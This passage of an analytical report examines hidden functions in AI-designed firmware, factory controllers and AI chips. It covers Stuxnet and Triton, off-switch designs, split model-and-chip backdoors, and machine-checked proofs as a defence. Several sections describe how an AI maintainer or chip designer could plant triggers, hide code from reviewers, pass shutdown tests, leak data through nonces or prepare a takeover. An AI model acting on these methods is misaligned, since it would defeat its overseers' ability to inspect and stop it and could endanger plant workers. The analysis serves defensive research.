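A lower price would change who inspects firmware and when. If a specialist team charged €50,000 to take apart the firmware of one controller, SPS would have had no reason to pay this before the trains stopped, even though it would have been far less than the €462,000 in penalties. If agents could do the job for €500, the railway could have had the software inspected on delivery and again after every update. Repeated inspection matters because both the steering check and the location checks arrived in later versions.

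Agents could also look for more patterns than CurveDiff, which finds only distance curves. They could search for every place where the software behaves differently depending on the date, the location, the steering angle or the time since the engine started. But legitimate engine firmware is full of such conditions. For example, a cold engine needs different treatment from a warm one.

Any manufacturer that applies for approval of a car in the United States must give the regulator a list of all auxiliary emission control devices, with a justification for each and the measurements it depends on (ICCT, 2016). Volkswagen could leave its device off the list because checking the list against the code was so laborious. If agents can make that comparison with little effort, the inspector only has to judge the odd conditions in the firmware that the manufacturer did not declare. A buyer of trains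 or factory controllers could demand a similar list in the contract.

It is hard to tell from public examples how good agents are at this, because Contag's analysis and Dragon Sector's talks are on the internet and a model asked to inspect the Volkswagen firmware might remember the answer. For this reason, the title of *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) describes its benchmark as "contamination-free", meaning that the solutions should not be in the models' training data. Even a good score would be little evidence that an agent can understand code that someone has deliberately disguised. *Humans vs. Machines* cites a paper on "LLM-resistant software protection", and a technique that protects legitimate software from copying would also protect a hidden function. An AI system that writes firmware could test each version against the available inspection agents and keep the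 one they misread.

Inspectors must also obtain the complete firmware, because the code alone may not be enough. The 73 images with disabled curves contained much the same recognition code as the others, and the difference lay in the constants. Many devices also have locks that prevent anyone from reading their memory. The law can also be an obstacle. Newag argues that only an authorised holder of the software may decompile it, and a small workshop may hesitate to inspect firmware if it could face a lawsuit for six million zloty.

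Cheaper reverse engineering probably favours inspectors when the hidden function depends on the outside world. A location lock has to contain the coordinates of a place, and a test detector has to contain something that resembles the test. An agent can compare these details with maps, calendars and published standards. But a secret message used as a trigger need not resemble anything, and Juniper's altered constant looked like any other random number. The most convenient trigger may be a command with the manufacturer's digital signature. Firmware that accepts remote updates already contains code to receive and obey such commands, and an agent that found this code would correctly report it as a normal feature.

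## Attacks on factory controllers: Stuxnet and Triton

Factory controllers have to accept new programs so that engineers can adjust the plant. The two best-known attacks on industrial controllers exploited this. Stuxnet sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, and Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. In both cases the attackers first had to break in, whereas an AI system that maintains a plant would already have permission to change the programs.

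### How Stuxnet hid at Natanz

The centrifuges at Natanz enrich uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed in a near vacuum. Iran's model, the IR-1, broke often. Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), an analysis by a control-system security specialist, explains that Iran coped by making centrifuges faster than it lost them and by adding a protection system. When a centrifuge vibrates too much, the system closes the valves around it, and engineers replace it while the others keep running. If the gas pressure then rises too far in the remaining centrifuges, the system opens an exhaust valve.

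The first version of Stuxnet attacked this protection system. It waited for a rare combination of process conditions, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop. The plant's own program kept running, but it received only the recording, and its commands no longer reached the valves. Stuxnet meanwhile closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but couldn't leave. It also kept the exhaust valves shut, and Langner thinks it did this by changing the calibration of the pressure sensors so that any pressure looked normal. The operators' screens and the automatic alarms relied on the false readings. Langner (2011) notes that the security company Symantec later confirmed his finding about the recorded inputs.

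In 2009 the attackers turned to a simpler method, aimed at the controllers that set the rotors' speed. About once a month, Stuxnet either raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, or slowed the rotors almost to a stop and brought them back up. A rotor vibrates as it passes through certain speeds, and each pass can break it. Langner found that Stuxnet suspended the controller's normal program during these attacks, although many accounts say it replayed sensor readings here too. A screen that took its figures from that controller would have shown the last speed stored before the attack, which would have looked right because the speed normally never changes.

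Stuxnet also infected the Windows computers that engineers would have used to check the controller's program for changes. Symantec's *Exploring Stuxnet's PLC Infection Process* describes how Stuxnet intercepted requests to read or write the program and altered the data on the way, so the engineers didn't see the added code. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* calls it "essentially a rootkit for PLCs". A rootkit is software that hides changes from a machine's owner. Reading the program from a clean computer would probably have revealed the change.

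The disguise had other weaknesses. A 21-second loop repeats about 171 times an hour, and real sensor readings almost never repeat exactly, so a short program that checked for repetition could have raised the alarm. A more careful attacker would generate fresh readings with realistic noise. Langner points out that during the later attack, staff could also have heard at least 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

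### The damage and the time to discovery

Somebody submitted a sample of the first version to VirusTotal, a shared antivirus service, in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. In 2010 a little-known Belarusian firm, VirusBlokAda, found the later version, which spread by itself and used stolen digital certificates and previously unknown flaws in Windows. Langner thinks the original attack might never have come to light without this cruder successor. Antivirus researchers noticed the break-in methods first, and it became clear only later that the code was sabotaging centrifuges.

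The amount of damage is disputed. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, which is roughly six of the plant's 164-centrifuge groups and more than the plant's usual breakage. They treat Stuxnet as a possible cause. Langner adds that nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems could in theory have had a completely different cause.

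Langner estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by two years, although it did not greatly reduce production. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, so even destroying every working machine would not have ended the programme. He thinks the attackers meant to wear the rotors out slowly and make the engineers doubt their own competence. The first version does seem to have monitored the centrifuges closely so that it could stop before a mass failure. But he also acknowledges that the attackers may have changed methods in 2009 because the first one had achieved nothing.

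Iran's equipment was unreliable, which helped hide the damage Stuxnet caused. In an official photograph from 2008, a control-room screen shows two centrifuges out of service, and evidently nobody thought this worth hiding. A few more failures in such a plant don't stand out. Old equipment would likewise help hide the damage if an AI maintainer deliberately wore out a factory's machinery, and the managers might ask that same AI to explain the breakdowns.

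### Triton and the plant's off-switch

Triton attacked safety controllers, the separate computers that shut a plant down when it becomes dangerous. Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack* describes such systems as normally idle but always ready.

Suppose the pressure in a reactor becomes dangerous once in ten years, and the safety controller fails to respond one time in 1,000. An explosion would then happen about once in 10,000 years. If somebody has made the controller ignore high pressure, one would happen about once in ten years. An attacker who also controls the ordinary PLC can cause one sooner by using it to raise the pressure. The tampering has no effect until the pressure becomes dangerous.

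In August 2017, intruders used Triton against the Saudi plant. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), a US defence document, describes Triton as an attempt to disable the plant's safety system by reprogramming its controllers' firmware. According to Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?*, the attackers reached the controllers through the plant's main control system, which somebody had connected to the safety system. The security company Dragos says the goal was to disable safety functions or make the controllers ignore unsafe conditions.

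A mistake by the attackers exposed them. Safety controllers contain redundant parts that check one another, and Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that investigators found the program code had failed this check. Some controllers then went into a safe state and shut the process down, which led the owner to seek the cause, and the investigation uncovered the malware. Chemical Processing's account concludes that the shutdown was an accident, since the attackers were trying to make the system respond wrongly in a later emergency.

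The controllers worked as designed, but this is only mildly reassuring. The security company Nozomi Networks concluded that the attack could have succeeded and that the malware may have been easier to write than people had assumed, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Nozomi Networks Triton attack against petrochemical plant could have succeeded*. If the code had passed the check, the plant would have kept running normally without the protection of its safety system. Engineers periodically trip safety systems to test them, but altered code could respond correctly to a test and fail later, as Volkswagen's engines polluted less during inspections than on the road.

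### Valves and gauges that no program controls

Stuxnet could keep the exhaust valves at Natanz closed because they depended on sensors and digital controllers. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure in a pipe overcomes the spring, so software cannot keep it shut.

A mechanical valve would have been awkward at Natanz, though. Uranium hexafluoride turns solid there at about 100 millibars, a tenth of atmospheric pressure, so the valve would have had to open well below that. An ordinary relief valve vents into the open and would have let air in. Iran would have needed a purely mechanical device that opened into an evacuated tank and responded to small pressure changes near vacuum. Most boilers and reactors run far above atmospheric pressure, and relief valves for them are cheap and familiar.

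A hard-wired trip is an electrical circuit that cuts the power when a switch detects too much speed, heat or pressure. It contains no program, so an attacker can't alter it remotely. A trip set at 70,000 revolutions per minute would have ended Stuxnet's high-speed runs, but it would have done nothing when Stuxnet slowed the rotors down. An emergency stop button that cuts the motor's power works whatever the PLC is doing, but if the button only sends a signal to the PLC, whether the machine stops depends on the PLC's program.

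Independent gauges are cheaper still. A dial on a pipe, with no data connection, shows the real pressure even when the control-room screen doesn't. However, somebody has to walk over, read it and take any difference seriously, and staff who have seen many faulty dials may well trust the screen instead.

All these devices guard only against dangers that an engineer foresaw, and they act only past a fixed limit. A relief valve won't detect that a batch of medicine is mixed slightly wrong, or that machinery will wear out in two years instead of ten. The devices also need maintenance, and an AI system that schedules inspections could let a relief valve corrode shut without changing a line of code. A person should therefore keep a separate list of these devices and test them.

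### AI systems that program the controllers

The large makers of industrial controllers now sell AI systems that write programs for these devices. In *Engineering at Scale* (2025), Schneider Electric claims its assistant cuts development time by 30 to 50 per cent, with human experts overseeing the results. Siemens goes further with its Eigen Engineering Agent, which works inside the company's engineering software. It writes PLC code, then checks and corrects it before presenting it to an engineer. Siemens has tested the agent with more than 100 companies in 19 countries and claims it finishes tasks two to five times faster than people.

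In November 2026 Siemens extended the agent to PCS 7, a control system used in industries such as chemicals, pharmaceuticals, and oil and gas. Such plants are among those where a hidden function could do the most harm.

So far, the companies say that a person signs off the work. Beckhoff's *Open, model-independent AI assistance for automation programming and controls engineering* (2026) describes an assistant whose every result an engineer approves before the software applies it. The customer can choose among models from several developers or run one locally, which would make it fairly easy to have a different model review the code. Beckhoff also plans a version for operating plants that will help staff find faults when an operator asks.

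An engineer's signature on code provides more assurance the longer the engineer has spent reviewing it. Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work* describes engineers as "reviewing output, rather than building from scratch". By Siemens' highest estimate of the time saved, a job that used to take a week now takes a day. If the engineer spent the other four days reading the code, no time would be saved.

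Siemens also reports that new engineers at a builder of car production lines used to need weeks to learn how a project was organized. Now they ask the agent which blocks of code control a station, and they are ready in days. This is useful, but people who know a plant only from the agent's answers may not notice what it leaves out. To hide a block of code, Stuxnet had to alter data between the controller and the engineer's screen. An agent could hide a block by leaving it out of its answer, although anyone who opened the project would still find it.

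### How well they do it

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written PLC programs by running them on simulated machinery. GPT-5.5 completed 84 per cent of the easy cases but only 24.5 per cent of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. Among the hard cases that ran, its programs broke a safety rule in 65 per cent of those involving motion control and 32 per cent of those involving materials handling. Across all tasks, its programs that passed a basic check of their format and connections still failed or broke a safety rule in 37 per cent of cases.

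One program closed a gripper, waited for a fixed time and then raised the lift. If the gripper was slow, though still within its permitted range, the lift went up without the workpiece. A reviewer could easily miss the problem because the commands were right and in the right order.

Another program, from a system that writes both the code and the checks, passed every check and then jammed. It would not release a workpiece until the receiving machine confirmed having it, but the machine couldn't confirm that until the workpiece was released. The checks contained the same error as the code.

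The models in the main comparison had one attempt and no tools. Newer agents that test and revise their work may do better, although GPT-5.5's results did not consistently improve when Kim and colleagues added four such workflows. Nobody has compared the simulated machinery with measurements from real equipment.

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked the programs on each scan, or round of a PLC's cycle. Across 301 tasks, eight models and four ways of using them, 84 per cent compiled, but only 72 per cent gave the right outputs on every scan.

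The team then examined 157 programs that had run but given wrong outputs. Checking only every fifth scan would have missed 34 of them (22 per cent), and checking only the last scan would have missed 98 (62 per cent). In one program, three of the four output bits were wrong for two scans until a reset corrected them. That error was accidental, but an attacker could write code that behaved the same way to open a valve briefly and leave no sign.

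Some tests also pass programs that fail some of the checks. *SemaPLC* (2026) presents an agent for writing PLC code and counts a program as verified if it satisfies at least 80 per cent of the properties checked. With ten properties, a program could fail two and still pass, even if one of them was the rule that opening a guard stops the machine. This threshold may be acceptable for comparing code generators, but a factory shouldn't accept a program on that basis.

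All three projects measured accidental errors, and none planted a hidden function. Their results still matter to the search for hidden functions, because accidental errors are so common that a deliberate one is hard to distinguish. An engineer who found the gripper's fixed wait would correct it and have no reason to ask whether the AI had put it there on purpose.

### The advice from governments

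In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the United States, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is their term for computers that control physical equipment. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. Where an AI system actively updates control logic, they want safety limits, alternative sensors or other points at which a person can intervene. They also want staff to know how to check the AI's output against vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses.

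The agencies also want plants to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment by hand, which would leave the plant without a usable manual fallback. In the takeover scenario, the point of no return would then come sooner.

The advice is voluntary and mainly covers AI that makes mistakes or that outsiders manipulate, but several of its measures would also help against an AI that hid something. For example, CISA recommends logging an AI system's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can separate its changes from everyone else's. CISA also describes language models as typically belonging in the business offices, away from the controllers. Schneider Electric had presented its PLC-writing assistant less than three weeks before the advice was published.

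### Radios in solar inverters

Suppliers often keep access to equipment after selling it. An inverter turns the current from solar panels into the kind the grid uses, and its maker can usually update it remotely. Utilities therefore put firewalls between their inverters and the makers. In May 2025 Reuters reported, in a story republished by TechCentral, that American experts who take grid equipment apart had found communication devices not listed in the product documents inside some Chinese-made inverters. Such a device could let somebody get around the firewall. One source also described undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

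The evidence is thin. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and could not find out how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined. pv magazine could not verify the claim (*Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters*, 2025). Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo". China's embassy in Washington objected to what it regarded as a smear on the country's infrastructure. Just Security's *Securing Solar* later presented the story with more certainty, describing the two anonymous people as "security experts" who reported finding the devices across the United States.

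An unlisted radio is hidden functionality, but not necessarily a weapon. A manufacturer might use one circuit board for several markets and leave the radio off the data sheet in some of them. To find out more, a laboratory would have to switch the device on, see whether it connects to a network and work out which commands it responds to.

Inverters would suit the takeover scenario because people buy them in large numbers for ordinary reasons. If 100,000 households each have a 10-kilowatt inverter running at full power, switching them all off at once removes a gigawatt, about the output of a large power station. But a hidden radio would help only where the owner has blocked the maker's update channel.

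### An intruder and a maintainer

Stuxnet's makers had to get malicious code into a guarded plant. According to Langner, they infected the devices of contractors, who unwittingly carried the code in on laptops and memory sticks. They also needed detailed intelligence about the plant, and he thinks they must have tested the attack on working centrifuges with real uranium hexafluoride. An AI that maintained a plant would already have the drawings, the programs and years of measurements from the real machines. It could also make a small change, see what happened, adjust it and explain it as routine tuning.

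A maintainer's greatest advantage is that it could avoid the kinds of mistake that exposed Stuxnet and Triton. VirusBlokAda noticed Stuxnet because of the way it broke into Windows, and a maintainer doesn't need to break in. Triton failed when redundant parts of a safety controller found a problem with the code. A maintainer would load the new program through the normal procedure, so every part would hold the same valid copy. If the maintainer also updated the archived program, comparing it with the controller's program would show no difference.

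An intruder may also lose control of the attack. Langner found no function in Stuxnet that could remove it from an infected controller, and the attack continued by itself after Iran's telecommunications provider cut Stuxnet's links to the attackers' servers in August 2010. By contrast, a maintainer who returns every week can postpone or repair a hidden function, or delete it before an inspection.

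But the AI maintainer also faces difficulties. Its code stays in the project under its name, where an engineer or a second AI system can read it at any time, so the hidden part has to look like ordinary control logic. If the owner keeps old versions where the AI can't edit them, an investigator can later see when each line was added. Once somebody finds a planted function in one factory, every other customer of the same agent will know where to look.

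A maintainer also has only the access that the owner grants it. An owner can let an AI system edit the PLC programs while keeping it away from the safety controllers. The owner can put those controllers on a separate network, have a different supplier program them, and choose ones that accept new code only after somebody turns a physical key. If the relief valves and trips are also independent of the PLCs, a bad PLC program should cause a shutdown rather than an explosion. It could still ruin products or wear out machinery, as Stuxnet did, because such damage can happen without crossing any limit that a safety device monitors.

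## Off-switches and hidden triggers in AI chips

A factory owner can keep the plant's safety controllers out of an AI maintainer's reach. Some researchers want a comparable safeguard inside AI chips, a built-in off-switch that would work even if somebody stole the chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes one such design. But an AI system that designed the whole chip would also design the off-switch.

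### How a chip would get permission to run

A stop signal can't reliably reach a stolen chip in a shielded room with no internet connection, so Petrie's chips stop working unless they keep receiving permission to run.

Each chip contains many small circuits called security blocks. A block performs some simple task that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or directing data, and has a counter for how many more operations it may perform. It gets permission as follows:

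1. When the chip powers up, the counter is at 0 and the block refuses to work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and the chip sends it to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce with a private key and returns the signature, which serves as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature with the matching public key, which is part of its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the counter goes up by a set amount.
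5. Each operation lowers the counter by one. At 0, the block stops until it gets another licence.

The public key can check signatures but can't create them, so a thief who takes the chip apart finds no secret to steal. An old licence is useless because it matches an old nonce. Suppose that a million chips with 10,000 blocks each receive two licences per block per day for five years. The chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is then

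3.65 × 10^13 licences ÷ 2^128 possible nonces ≈ 10^−25.

(Petrie gets the same result with 1,000 blocks per chip, but this is a slip, since the sum needs 10,000.)

### Why there are thousands of blocks

An attacker who has the chip could find and disable a single off-switch. If thousands are spread over the chip, the attacker has to disable most of them without damaging the tasks they perform. If an attacker could alter one block safely 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of altering all 10,000 without an error would be 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. Even if every attempt succeeded, each chip would take about a week at a minute per block.

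The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 per cent.

The arithmetic is right, but area also depends on how tightly the transistors fit together, and the sum leaves out the wiring that carries nonces and licences across the chip. The real area could be several times larger and still be modest. A chipmaker would worry more that a faulty block could stop a customer's chip by mistake.

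Petrie's main concern is a wealthy private group, such as a secret billion-dollar project, that wants to unlock 10,000 or more chips. A more ambitious version of the design would also resist a government that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them. The paper mentions that somebody could sabotage the chip during design or manufacture. Extra blocks would not help against this, so it proposes auditing the design and photographing a sample of finished chips.

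### When an AI designs the off-switch

Engineers would normally write the RTL for a security block once and copy it 10,000 times. If an AI system wrote that code, it could add a rule that stops the counter from falling after the block receives a secret value. Every copy would contain the rule, so this one addition could disable all 10,000 blocks. The one-in-22,000 calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently, which would no longer be true.

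The AI could also leave the counter unchanged and add a second public key whose private key it held. Petrie's design allows for more than one key, so a reviewer might assume the extra one belonged to a backup authority. Or the AI could place the blocks so that some route through the chip avoids them all. Each block would work correctly, but a program that used only that route would never need a licence.

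Tampering with the random numbers would be harder to notice. Becker and colleagues' trojan could limit a generator to about 4.3 billion possible outputs that still looked random. If a security block had such a generator, an attacker could save old licences and reuse them when their nonces came up again. A thousand chips would receive 20 million licences a day, or 4.3 billion in about seven months. Because some nonces would repeat, those licences would cover about 63 per cent of all possible nonces. In the main design a licence isn't tied to a particular chip, so the saved licences would work on any of the chips.

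The nonces could also serve as a covert channel. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes of apparently random numbers for each round of licences, and could replace them with encrypted data without anyone noticing. Petrie acknowledges that operators of isolated data centres may worry about letting data out, but estimates the amount at about 10 kilobytes, enough for only about 600 blocks.

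An AI that was preparing a takeover might want the off-switch blocks to halt the chips on a secret signal, so that it could shut down the ones its opponents relied on. Reviewers would not be surprised to find a circuit that can stop the chip, since the blocks are designed to do that.

### Checking the off-switch

One defence is to have someone other than the original AI design some of the blocks. Petrie suggests mixing several designs in one chip, including one that replaces random numbers with a permanent count of past licences and another that uses no cryptography. This helps only if the designs come from different people or unrelated AI systems, because a single AI could put the same secret rule in all of its designs. Even with independent designs, the original AI can still route data around the blocks if it is the one fitting them into the chip.

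Unusual designs may also have weaknesses of their own. The block without cryptography stores 10,000 secret bits, and each nonce selects 50 of them. After five years of monthly licences, an eavesdropper might know half of the secret and have to guess about 25 bits. Petrie estimates that this would take about a year at one guess a second. But an attacker who could request a fresh nonce every second could wait for one with at most 12 unknown bits, which would take about two hours on average. Trying every combination of those bits would take just over an hour more. A designer who noticed this problem could fix it by limiting how often a block issues nonces.

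Buyers could also photograph a sample of chips, but this would reveal only what the factory had changed. To find something the designer hid, an engineer has to study the circuit itself. An engineer could study a security block of 9,000 gates far more thoroughly than a whole AI chip, but would also have to trace how the security blocks connect to the rest of the chip, because an AI could have left a way around them there.

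Regular shutdown tests are a more direct check. A data centre with 100,000 chips could withhold licences from 1,000 of them each week and test every chip about once every two years. This would catch ordinary faults and blocks that never worked, but not a block that shuts the chip down correctly until it receives a secret value. An AI running on the chip could supply that value because it influences the data the chip processes. To avoid detection, it would only have to avoid supplying the value during tests.

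The last option is to cut the power from outside the chip. No circuit can compute without electricity, so a breaker works whatever the designer did. The operators also have to disconnect the data centre's backup batteries and generators, and the breaker must not depend on software that the AI can reach. This method only works if people know where the chips are and can get to the switch. For a known data centre, a manual breaker is better protection against the chip's designer than anything inside the chip. It can't stop stolen chips, which are what Petrie's blocks are mainly for, or an AI that has already copied itself to another building.

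### A backdoor split between a model and a chip

An AI system might design a chip and also train the neural network that runs on it. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that needs both parts. The altered network reacts to a small pattern in an image but still classifies the image correctly. Circuits added to the chip detect the reaction and change the answer, so the network behaves correctly when it is tested on an ordinary computer without them.

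The team tested this on four standard image collections. With the altered chip, the simplest version of the attack produced the attacker's chosen answer every time the pattern appeared. A version that spread the signal over three artificial neurons succeeded 93 to 100 per cent of the time. Without the chip, the pattern led to that answer at most 0.6 per cent of the time. The changes lowered the network's accuracy on normal images by less than three percentage points.

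Two tools that search for doctored networks did not detect the split backdoor, but this is weak evidence that splitting hides it, because they also missed an ordinary backdoor that the team used for comparison. Two other tools, which examine a network's internal activity, provide stronger evidence. They caught between 81 and 100 per cent of the images that activated the ordinary backdoor, but did no better than chance against the split one.

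The usual cleanup methods failed too. Amgain and colleagues retrained the network and removed neurons that seemed unimportant, but the simplest attack still worked every time, and the three-neuron version worked in 89.5 to 100 per cent of cases. Retraining corrects a network's wrong answers, and this network gave no wrong answers when it was tested without the chip.

The circuits added at most about 0.1 per cent to the chip's area and 3.4 per cent to its power use. On the largest of the three chip designs, the extra area was 0.004 per cent. The paper calls the circuits undetectable, but the team did not make a chip or test the design with any hardware trojan detector. On the smallest chip, the circuits would be near the minimum size that Becker and colleagues thought power measurements could typically detect, and on the largest, well below it. If the factory had added the circuits, an inspector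 with a microscope might also see the extra gates.

The study covers specialised chips for devices such as cars and sensors, not the general-purpose graphics chips (GPUs) that data centres use. It is therefore more relevant to robots and factory cameras than to the computers that run large AI models. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security (*A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*) that he expects the method to carry over to language models on specialised chips, and that the team is now working on this. He recommends examining the manufactured silicon and monitoring the model's internal activity while it runs.

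The added circuits can also include a counter that keeps the backdoor dormant until, for example, a car has travelled a certain distance. An off-switch with such a counter could pass every shutdown test for its first three years and then stop working.

### Changing a model after the checks

A model can also change after its owner has verified it. In October 2026 CNN reported on research by Eclypsium, a company that sells security products for hardware and firmware (Lyngaas, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers*, 2026). Eclypsium's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), describes Nvidia as a partner in the work.

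The Taiwanese report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人* (何, 2026) describes two demonstrations in which researchers remotely altered a model's weights. The model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan in one, and advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home in the other. Eclypsium said that such an attack can take less than a minute, that users notice nothing, and that other companies' hardware is also vulnerable. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks them.

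This attack targeted working machines, and nobody had planted anything in their chips. It matters for hidden functions because owners usually check a model's file before they load it. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's term "integrity gap" for the difference between the file that passed the check and the model actually running. A trojan in the chip could exploit the same gap without changing the file.

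*AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Toronto cut a model's accuracy from 80 to 0.1 per cent by flipping a single bit in a GPU's memory. Users would notice such a collapse immediately, so it would suit sabotage better than manipulation. Occasional wrong advice, for example about chest pain, would be much harder to spot among thousands of good answers.

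### The dispute over exported chips

Governments also argue about controls inside chips, mostly because of smuggling. In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify the location of exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) lists three possible ways to do this: inspecting the buildings, having companies attest to the chips' location, or having the chips send a signal.

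A trusted server can limit how far away a chip could be by timing its reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so, allowing for the round trip, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The chip also has to prove its identity with a secret key. If its designer kept a copy, another computer could answer in the chip's place.

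On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American calls for tracking features and claims that Nvidia's remote-shutdown technology was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

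Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in the August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a kill switch in hardware would be a vulnerability, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit it and the owner couldn't remove it. He didn't object to optional software that the owner controls, such as a service for finding a lost phone.

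Reber's argument is strongest against a secret switch with a single key. Petrie's design is public, and using the authoriser's keys could require the agreement of several parties. But whoever controlled those keys would still have great power. An attacker who stole them could run any chip, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie proposes limiting the damage with guarded backups and separate keys for different batches of chips. An AI system that gained control of the authoriser could shut down its opponents' computers without planting a trojan.

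Nvidia could tell Chinese buyers that the H20 had no hidden switch, but they had no practical way to confirm it. Any laboratory that took the chip apart would have had to analyze billions of transistors without the design files. Anyone who buys an AI-designed chip has the same problem.

By 2026 the American debate was mainly about whether the bill's tracking requirements were feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. He had no written confirmation of this, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment.

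Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require the tool, previously optional, for customers outside the United States that rent out AI computing power. Because the tool is software, those customers can inspect and replace it more easily than a circuit.

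Three days later Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Politico, quoted in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), called this a significant endorsement. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three measures. Congress had not passed the combined bill as of 4 December.

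As Faisal describes it, the Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring, neither of which stops a chip from working. If chipmakers meet the requirement with a new circuit, buyers will know that it exists and what it is supposed to do, but they will still have to find out whether the circuit, which holds a secret key and communicates with the outside world, does anything else.

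## Machine-checked proofs for designs from an untrusted source

A buyer could make the designer prove that a chip has no hidden functions, instead of searching for them. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that people accept AI-made software and hardware only with a mathematical proof that they meet the users' specification. A small program that people understand would check the proof, so the buyer wouldn't have to trust the AI or follow its reasoning.

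### A proof with every design

The idea predates modern AI. George Necula's 1998 thesis introduced proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a proof that it will obey certain rules when it runs. Early uses were modest, such as proving that a program never confuses one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find proofs that code obeys much more demanding rules, including proofs too complex for people to create.

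They divide the work into four steps: discovering a method, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. People would stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI. AI could do the other steps, but it could not write the proof checker. Critical hardware would refuse to run any code that lacked a valid proof.

A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking it only means going through the steps in order. A checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, can be written in 300 lines of Python.

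A buyer who rejects any design that arrives without a valid proof is applying a strict form of Christiano's policy of sending back anything that isn't obviously fine.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proofs will work against a very capable adversary. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety rule exists, there must be some way to break the rule, and a powerful AI may find it. The logic is sound, but a proof that exists may be far too long for anyone to find, and the argument applies only to rules that somebody has written down.

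### A stop line for a motor

Suppose that an AI system designs a chip to control a motor. The buyer has one rule: if the stop line is 1 at any clock tick, the motor output must be 0 at the next tick, whatever state the chip is in. Let S be the stop line, R the command to run, and M the motor output at the next tick. An honest design could be

M = R AND (NOT S).

The proof is short. When S is 1, NOT S is 0, and R AND 0 is always 0. Nothing else on the chip appears in the formula, so nothing else can keep the motor running.

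A dishonest design could add a 64-bit register K, which holds the latest message from the network, and compare it with a secret value:

M = R AND ((NOT S) OR (K = secret)).

When S is 1, this reduces to R AND (K = secret), so the motor keeps running if the secret message has arrived. Random testing would almost certainly miss this. A formal verification program works on the formula itself, so it quickly finds that the rule fails when R is 1 and K has the secret value, which reveals the trigger.

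A cleverer designer could store only a hash of the secret and compare it with the hash of K. The verification program might then fail to find the trigger, because it would have to reverse the hash. But the buyer doesn't need to find it, because if a trigger exists, the rule is false and has no valid proof. The AI couldn't supply one, and the buyer would reject the chip. Requiring a proof also defeats the signature-check backdoor of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues wherever the buyer can state exactly what the model must do, which is easy for a stop line but much harder for loan decisions.

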